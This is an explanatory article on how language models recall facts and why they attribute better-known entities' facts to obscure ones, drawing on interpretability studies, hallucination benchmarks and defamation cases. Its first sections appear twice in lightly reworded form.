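# Why Language Models Give Obscure Entities the Facts of Famous Ones

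## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. It can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, because training on a huge body of text has left traces of those facts inside it. It does worse on people, places and papers that few texts mention. In some of its errors, it gives an obscure thing a fact that is true of something better known, such as giving a little-known composer the birthplace of a famous one. The proposed explanations for these errors build on research into how models recall facts correctly.

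### From text to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. An unusual name typically breaks into several tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If the model gives "basketball" the highest probability, it must store some link between Jordan and his sport.

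A language model stores facts in its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model used in much of the early research on recall, has 1.5 billion weights, and the largest current models have hundreds of times as many. The weights get their values in pretraining. A training program runs the model on text from the web, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Facts end up in the weights because they help the model predict text, not because anyone enters them one at a time.

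Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A fine-tuned model will normally answer a question, whereas a model that has only been pretrained may treat it as the start of a document and continue with more questions. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. The list that belongs to one token at one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates it by addition:

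*new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output*

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has multiple attention heads, which compute how much to copy from each token. In a model that writes from left to right, attention cannot copy from later tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) processes each token separately and adds information that its weights associate with the incoming hidden state. Many researchers therefore picture the MLP as an associative memory, in which the key "France" retrieves the value "Paris", an example from Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026). In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) place much of a transformer's factual knowledge in its MLPs but call the storage mechanism "still unclear". After the last layer, the hidden state at the last token determines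 the probabilities for the next one.

### One correct recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Milan, is located in, Italy). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should produce the object.

Later work starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). It uses the example prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". The two most important tokens are "Music", where the subject ends, and "by", where the prompt ends and the model has to predict the answer. Because a token can't attend to later tokens, the hidden state at "Music" can't contain information about the relation, "is owned by". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about left-to-right models in general,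 that a subject token has no access to a relation on its right. The model therefore has to combine the subject and the relation at a later token.

According to Geva and colleagues, recall goes like this:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the subject. They add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at its last token, whether or not the prompt will need them.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
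3. In the upper layers, attention heads at that last token use the relation to draw the fitting attribute, Apple, out of the enriched subject.

The evidence comes from tests of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 1,200 prompts each. To check the enrichment, the researchers converted hidden states into tokens, as though each state came from the final layer. In GPT-J, the tokens for the American football player Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". At the peak of enrichment, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten early MLPs in a row cut that share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The conversion is only approximate, especially in the early layers, but the difference between the two cuts is large.

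The last token of a name matters because it is the only token in the name that the model processes with access to the whole name. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and the full name is available only at "nea".

The researchers worked out the order of the other two steps by blocking the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

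Attention does more than copy information to the last token. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's hidden state would predict. Attention then raised it to the top. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output ranked the final answer first. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, which suggests that attention stores some factual knowledge, as the MLPs do.

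A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had used a different test to identify the subject's last token as important to recall. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first was a normal run, which gave "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which tended to spoil the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, to measure how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

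Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their three steps describe correct recall. The model may or may not go through the same steps when it gives a wrong answer.

### What held up in newer models

The order of the steps in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and small, has held up well in later models. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four newer models by copying the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another. Suppose the state comes from a prompt about the language of Japan and is copied into a prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers, the usual result was "French", which combines the relation from the copied state with the country from the receiving prompt. In the late layers, the result was "Japanese". Across the four models, the copied relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the copied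 subject did.

Information about the country was already present at the country's own token in the early layers. When Agarwal swapped the hidden state at that token in those layers, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases, whereas a swap at the last token changed it in about 2%. The prompts were short fill-in-the-blank sentences and the models had at most 8 billion weights, so the exact layer numbers should not carry over to larger models.

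Researchers agree less on which components do the enriching. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older tests on 17 models. Early MLPs dominated in the GPT and Llama families, as expected, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the noise-and-restore test and found that early MLPs at the subject's last token are the main site in all four models it covers, including Qwen, where early attention is a secondary site. One of Choe and colleagues' own tests also fits poorly with their conclusion, since disabling the early attention layers barely reduced the effect. They attribute this to the method, and a more forceful version of the test did support their conclusion. Early attention probably does matter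 in Qwen models, but I am less sure that it matters more than the MLPs.

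## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. It can answer many factual questions without looking anything up because training on a huge body of text has left traces of those facts inside it. It does worse on people, places and papers that few texts mention, and sometimes gives them facts that are true of something better known. For example, it may give a little-known composer the birthplace of a famous one. The proposed explanations for these errors build on research into how models recall facts correctly.

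### From text to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. An unusual name typically breaks into several tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, use the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If the model gives "basketball" the highest probability, it must store some link between this man and his sport.

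A language model stores a fact in its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model used in much of the early research on recall, has 1.5 billion weights, and the largest current models have hundreds of times as many. The weights get their values in pretraining, when a program runs the model over text from the web, compares its prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Facts end up in the weights without anyone entering them individually, because they help the model predict text.

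Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Before fine-tuning, a model may treat a question as the start of a document and continue with more questions, but afterward it will normally answer. Models acquire most of their factual knowledge during pretraining.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. The list that belongs to one token at one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates it by addition:

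*new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output*

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute how much to copy from each token. In a model that writes from left to right, attention never copies from later tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token separately and adds information that its weights associate with the incoming hidden state. Many researchers therefore picture the MLP as an associative memory. In an example from Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the key "France" retrieves the value "Paris". How trained models do this is less settled. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues place much of a transformer's factual knowledge in its MLPs but call the storage mechanism "still unclear". After the last layer, the hidden state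 at the last token determines the probabilities for the next one.

### One correct recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Milan, is located in, Italy). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should produce the object.

Later work starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Its example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". The two most important tokens are "Music", where the subject ends, and "by", where the prompt ends and the model has to predict the answer. Because attention only reaches back, the hidden state at "Music" can't contain information about the words after it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about left-to-right models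 in general, where a subject token has no access to a relation that comes after it. The model therefore has to combine the subject and the relation at a later token.

According to Geva and colleagues, recall goes like this:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the subject. They add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at its last token, whether or not the prompt will need them.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
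3. In the upper layers, attention heads at that last token use the relation to draw the fitting attribute, Apple, out of the enriched subject.

The evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 1,200 prompts each. To check the enrichment, the researchers converted hidden states into tokens, as though each state came from the final layer. In GPT-J, the state for the American football player Joe Montana yielded tokens including "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". At the peak, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced that share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The conversion is only approximate, especially in the early layers, but the difference between the two reductions is large.

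The last token of a name matters because it is the first point at which the model has the whole name. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so the model doesn't have the full name until "nea".

Researchers found the order of the other two steps by blocking the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the sensitive layers were earlier, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

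Attention does more than copy information to the last token. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's hidden state would predict, and attention then moved it to the top. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, the final answer was the top-ranked token in at least one layer's attention output. In roughly a third of these extractions (30% in GPT-2, 39% in GPT-J), the researchers found an attention head whose weights link the subject to the answer, which suggests that some factual knowledge is stored in attention as well as in the MLPs.

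A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had also found that the subject's last token was important, using a different test. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal and gave "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which tended to make the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, to measure how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

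Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their three steps describe correct recall. The model may or may not go through the same steps when it gives a wrong answer.

### What held up in newer models

The order of the steps has held up well in models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-J. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four such models by copying the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another. Suppose the hidden state comes from a prompt about the language of Japan and is copied into a prompt about the capital of France. Copying it in the middle layers typically produces "French", because the relation (language) comes from the copied state while the country still comes from the receiving prompt. Copying it in the late layers produces "Japanese". Across the four models, the copied relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers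 before the copied subject did.

Information about the country was already present at the country's own token in the early layers. When Agarwal swapped the hidden state there, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases, whereas a swap at the last token in the same layers changed it in about 2%. The prompts were short fill-in-the-blank sentences and the models had at most about 8 billion weights, so the exact layer numbers may not hold for larger models.

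Researchers agree less on which components do the enriching. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the older tests on 17 models. Early MLPs contributed most in the GPT and Llama families, as expected, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the noise-and-restore test, early MLPs are the main site at the subject's last token in all four models it covers, including Qwen, where early attention comes second. One of Choe and colleagues' own tests also fits poorly with their conclusion, because disabling the early attention layers barely reduced the effect. They attribute this to the method, and a more forceful version did support them. Early attention probably does matter in Qwen models, but the evidence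 that it matters more than the MLPs is weaker.

The biggest revision is to the idea that a fact is stored in one place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, at the positions of her name, fed some layers the hidden states for Bill Gates instead. They then searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but would not if any layer were removed. These sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between the layers. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set could also produce the answer. It remains unclear whether a model ever uses these backups without this intervention. Still, there may often be no good answer to which layer stores a given fact.

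Extraction has also turned out to involve several mechanisms whose contributions add up, according to Popovič and Färber's summary of the field in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026). *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes a simple case, in which the prompt names a year. The year affects the answer partly by changing the subject's hidden state and partly through a direct link to the last token, and both routes operate in most prompts.

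### Rare facts

Web text mentions a few things constantly and most things hardly ever. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the failures that persist on this "long tail" of rare knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count went from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to above 55%. When they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so the link is probably causal. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measures popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. GPT-3 answered 35% of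 its 14,000 questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Newer models do better overall but have the same weakness. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, and for 37 of the models, the quality of the references rose with the amount of literature on the topic. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

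A rare fact may be missing from a model's weights, or the model may have stored it but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Then they removed the passage and asked four questions about the fact, counting it as recalled only if the model answered all four correctly. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by about 20 points for the least-visited pages and 11 for the most-visited. Much of the difficulty for strong recent models therefore seems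 to be recall. But anything with a Wikipedia page is already fairly prominent, and storage may well fail more often for people and places without one.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states or other internal signals. To build one that predicts errors, they might record the hidden state at the last token for a thousand questions, label each of the model's answers right or wrong, fit a formula that separates the two groups, and test it on new questions. Popovič and Färber trained probes to tell which of five relations a sentence expresses. With five examples of each relation, the probes reached up to 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. A successful probe shows that information can be read from the model's internal signals, but not that the model uses it. In Agarwal's experiments, for example, the country was available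 many layers before it controlled the answer.

AUROC, the usual score for such a detector, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

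## What counts as a borrowed fact

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, answered "Kaplan, Yi Tay" when researchers asked it who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". Tay did lead the work on that paper, so only "Kaplan" is wrong. Jared Kaplan is an author of a different, better-known paper on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves as it grows.

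Some errors of this kind are accusations. In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT's output named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal. Sands (2023) reports in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* that the output stated Hood had pleaded guilty and gone to prison. Hood did work at the company involved, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but his lawyers said he had alerted the authorities and was never charged (Prakash, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, 2023).

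Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowed people. The descriptions fit defendants in trials he had covered, as heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains. The claims disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but Copilot was repeating them a few days later.

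### Three conditions

A borrowed fact is a statement by a model that meets three conditions:

1. It is false of the target, the entity that the question is about.
2. It is true of, or typical of, something that is better known than the target or more strongly associated with what the question mentions.
3. The model gave it because of that association.

Defining borrowed facts by fame alone would be too narrow. In a test from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer mistakes when the wrong one was more famous.

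Anyone with an encyclopedia can check that a statement is false of the target and true of something else. It is harder to show that the model gave the answer because it associates the target with that other thing. A match is not enough, because there are so many famous people that almost any wrong answer will be true of one of them. Suppose a model wrongly says that an obscure composer came from Vienna. Schubert did, but so did many other musicians, and Vienna is a plausible guess for any composer.

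Researchers can show the cause by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the probabilities of the possible next tokens moved. They called an error an associated hallucination if the probabilities moved more than they did on average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. This test shows whether an answer depends on the subject, but it doesn't identify the other entity, if there is one, that the content came from.

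The other kind of evidence comes from the training text. Researchers can count the documents that mention both the target and the suspected source. They can also retrain a model without those documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they studied correct answers.

Neither kind of evidence is available for the cases above. Zhang and colleagues had no access to DeepSeek's training data, so their explanation of the Kaplan answer is an inference. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the Bernklau case to the words near his name in training text, but only presumes that the text included his articles. Copilot can also search the web, so it may instead have mixed up articles it had just retrieved. The Kaplan, Bernklau and Hood cases are probably all borrowed facts, but nobody has demonstrated the cause.

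### Three routes to a wrong answer

On the default route, the target has almost no effect on the answer, and the model gives the most common answer for that kind of question. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Adam Doe was born in". A model may continue with "London" because its training text links London closely with the words "was born in", not because it has borrowed the birthplace of a particular person. Researchers can test for this route by swapping in other unfamiliar names. If the model still answers "London", the name made no difference.

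Cheang and colleagues have a similar example, in which a model gives Portland as the birthplace of someone named Brenda Johnston. Portland may also be a default, but it is not an obvious one for an American birthplace. A model that ignores the name could equally be picking a city more or less at random, which would be an error but not a borrowed fact.

On the neighbor route, the model's hidden state for the target resembles its hidden state for a neighbor, so the model retrieves the neighbor's attribute. The Kaplan answer probably belongs here because the two papers have similar titles and topics, although Zhang and colleagues did not compare the hidden states. They call the error overshadowing, meaning that the common phrase "scaling law" determined the answer even though the rest of the title should have led to a different one.

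In a wrong-relation error, the model retrieves something truly associated with the target but puts it in the wrong relation. Cheang and colleagues give the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he built his career in Chicago, and the city often appears near his name. The target of a borrowed fact can therefore be famous. Obama is one of the most written-about people in the world, and all that writing strengthens his link to Chicago. People make this mistake too. Cheang and colleagues also present "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct statement, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere.

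The accusations against Hood and Bernklau look like wrong-relation errors. Hood had a real connection with the bribery case and Bernklau with the trials, but the chatbots gave them the wrong role. Bernklau's case could also have come by the neighbor route, because Copilot attributed to him the crimes of the defendants, who are his neighbors in the sense that the same articles mention them. The routes differ in what happens inside the model, and the wording of an answer often fits more than one.

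### Hard cases

A correct guess doesn't count as a borrowed fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may answer "Sweden" because it has stored that fact about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. The answer is true either way, so it isn't borrowed, even if the model would have made the same guess about a Lindgren from Minnesota. Such guesses may be common. Saynova and colleagues inspected 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recall. They judged that 510 probably relied on superficial cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized the fact. A count of borrowed facts will therefore understate how often a model guesses from such cues, because it leaves out correct guesses.

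**A nationality guessed from a name.** Saynova and colleagues also mention a model that makes Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea because of the form of the name. If a real Kye Ji-Su were Canadian, this would be a borrowed fact, since South Korean citizenship is typical of people with such names and the name prompted the answer. None of the routes fits neatly, but the neighbor route is the closest, with many neighbors supplying the fact instead of one. The answer is not a pure default because it depends on the name.

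Saynova and colleagues studied such guesses in isolation by using names from a name generator, so the model can't have memorized anything about them. They kept the predictions that ranked in the top three for at least five wordings of the prompt. A guess based on a name can thus be as stable across wordings as a memorized fact. Such a guess also depends on the subject's tokens, so blocking attention to them would probably change the answer, just as it does when the model has memorized something about the person.

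**Merged namesakes.** Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name with others on Wikipedia. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, a figure in American football. A standard accuracy score, which checks each claim separately against Wikipedia, gave this biography 100%.

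Chiang and Lee devised a stricter score that groups the claims a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against one person's page. A biography that combined facts about three men named John Hemming scored 71% on it, down from 100% on the original score. Across 500 names shared by more than one person, all four open models they tested tended to mix people up. Human annotators checked biographies from two of the models, and for those two the stricter score was 8% to 16% lower than the original.

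Whether a merged biography contains a borrowed fact depends on whom the question was about. "Tell me about Dick Hanley" does not specify which man is meant, and if neither is better known or more strongly associated with the name, neither can be identified as the source. The answer is then a false mixture with no identifiable borrowed fact. The case of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace professor, is clearer. Microsoft's search engine Bing combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of trying to join the Taliban. Bing joined their stories with "However", and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* that he knew of no other site that connected the two men. If the user was looking up the professor, the conviction is a borrowed fact because it is false of him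 but true of a more newsworthy man.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a similar error. According to a 2026 Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, a Google AI summary called him a sex offender, and he says the claim came from articles about another man with the same last name. No court has tested his allegations yet.

Chiang and Lee's models wrote biographies from Wikipedia passages in the prompt, and search summaries also draw on retrieved pages, so the facts need not have come from the model's weights. In such cases, the model had the right information in its context but failed to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, a task called binding.

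**An error copied from the training text.** *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". If several websites give an obscure composer the wrong birthplace and a model repeats it, the model has recalled what it learned about the right person, so the error is not a borrowed fact, even if the websites' writers had confused the composer with someone more famous. The only way to rule out copying is to search the training text for the false statement. Copying can't explain all such errors, though, because Zhang and colleagues also produced them in models that they had trained only on true statements they controlled.

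No text can contain a fact about something with a wholly invented name, so whatever a model says about it must come from elsewhere. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 plausible terms and names made by recombining pieces of real ones, excluding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Gemma 3 12B answered instead of declining in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%, although Llama also declined relatively often when the thing was real. Newer models still have the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely went wrong when asked whether an invented term existed (6.3%), but did so 41.6% of the time when asked what the term meant.

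Many of these answers are inventions with no identifiable source. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name. This output alone doesn't show that the details belong to a real accident. But Jung and Gonen also describe "silent substitution", in which a model explains a real thing with a similar name. A model asked about the invented term "deathinducing excitation" can instead explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. If it presents this as the meaning of the invented term, it has probably borrowed facts about the complex. If it says that the user may have meant the complex, it has made no false statement.

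Invented names are useful for studying obscure ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer questions about invented things correlated strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). But invented names can't reproduce every kind of borrowed fact, because an invented person has no true associations that a model could put in the wrong relation.

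### Errors that disappear under rephrasing

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide wrong answers according to whether the model can also produce the right one. They reword the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. If any version brings out the right answer, the original error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people readily say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If no version produces the right answer but at least one makes the model express uncertainty, Kim and colleagues don't call the error a hallucination.

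They applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which had to answer factual questions from memory. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations, so the models could supply the right answer to most of the questions they got wrong. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that strong models store many facts they fail to recall. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, because most moved into the uncertain group.

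The labels depend on which rewordings the researchers try. One more rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. In practice, labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with those based on thirty. The distinction also matters for correcting errors, since seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations.

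A borrowed fact is defined by where the wrong answer comes from, so it can be either a semantic illusion or a confabulation. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago would almost certainly answer Honolulu to some other wording of the question, so the error is a semantic illusion. If it says Adam Doe was born in London, the error is more likely a confabulation, since the model has no birthplace to recall. But the source of the wrong answer doesn't always determine the type of error. A model can give a default answer when it has stored the right one but fails to recall it, and it may give a neighboring entity's attribute under every wording if it barely distinguishes the two entities.

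Saynova and colleagues reword questions for a different purpose, to check whether the model keeps giving the same answer. If a model moves someone's birthplace from Portland to Denver to Leeds as the wording changes, they count the answers as guesswork, whereas Kim and colleagues would call the error a confabulation. The most useful rewording for detecting a borrowed fact removes the suspected source. For example, a researcher could ask DeepSeek who compared how different model architectures improve with size, without using the phrase "scaling laws". If Kaplan's name disappeared from the answer, the phrase had probably led the model to name him.

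## Whether the wrong answer is usually the more famous one

If a model gives a little-known chemist the wrong university, calling that university "more famous" mixes three claims. The wrong university may be more popular, meaning that more texts mention it. It may co-occur more with the chemist, meaning that more documents mention the two together. Or it may have a stronger link to the relation in the question, for example because its name often follows the words "professor at".

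Wrong answers are often more popular than the right ones, but most don't co-occur more with the target. For films and songs, they aren't clearly more popular than random guesses would be. A link between the wrong answers and the relation would explain several results, but researchers have mostly inferred this link rather than measured it.

### Measures of popularity and association

Few developers publish their training text, so researchers usually estimate an entity's popularity from Wikipedia or from Wikidata, its database of structured facts. They may count page views or sitelinks (roughly, the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the entity). *Beyond Questions* (2026) instead counts the Wikidata statements about it. These counts reflect how much attention people pay to an entity, which may not match how often the training text mentions it.

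The simplest measure of association is document co-occurrence, the number of documents that mention both entities. A famous university will share some documents with almost anyone by chance, however. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

*PMI = log₂ [(documents with both × all documents) ÷ (documents with the target × documents with the answer)]*

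Suppose that, in a collection of a million documents, the chemist appears in 20, her true university in 200 and a famous university in 20,000. Four documents mention her with the true university and six with the famous one. The famous university is therefore 100 times as common overall and also appears with her more often. But if the names were scattered at random, she would share an average of 0.004 documents with the true university and 0.4 with the famous one. She appears with the true university 1,000 times as often as expected by chance, which is a PMI of about 10 bits, and with the famous one 15 times as often, or 3.9 bits.

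PMI, however, exaggerates coincidences between rare names. If a tiny college appears in ten documents and one of them happens to mention the chemist, its PMI with her is 12.3 bits, higher than her true university's.

None of these numbers depends on what the documents say about the two entities. All six documents that mention the chemist with the famous university might be about a guest lecture she gave there. In that case, a model that named the university as her employer could be making a wrong-relation error. To measure the link for employment specifically, a researcher would have to count only the documents that say where someone works.

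The popularity of the target is separate from the popularity of the wrong answer. A model is less likely to know facts about an obscure target, but that doesn't determine whether it will give a wrong answer, or which one. *Beyond Questions* sorted 600 entities into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements. From the least to the most popular group, the share of the known facts that GPT-5.4 produced rose from 24% to 39%, while the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. Some errors are more common for popular targets. In the test by Cheang and colleagues, associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on the subject, rose from 1% of answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular.

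### What models answer when they are wrong

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted documents in the models' actual training text. They tested GPT-J and three smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. The prompts were short, unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 relations.

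Some of GPT-J's errors fit the co-occurrence claim well. It placed the Belgian film *La Promesse* in France, which appears with the title in 3,420 documents, compared with 87 for Belgium. It gave Google (5,167 documents) instead of Nokia (1,744) as the owner of Bell Labs. It also gave London (246) instead of Detroit (19) as Tim Mitchell's birthplace. That example is weaker because many people are called Tim Mitchell, so the documents may be about someone else, and London could be a default answer for any birthplace.

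In only 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share was 0% when the right answer was the word that co-occurred most, and it rose to 95% when the right answer ranked near the bottom. Much of that rise is arithmetic, because the lower the right answer ranks, the more words there are that co-occur with the subject more often.

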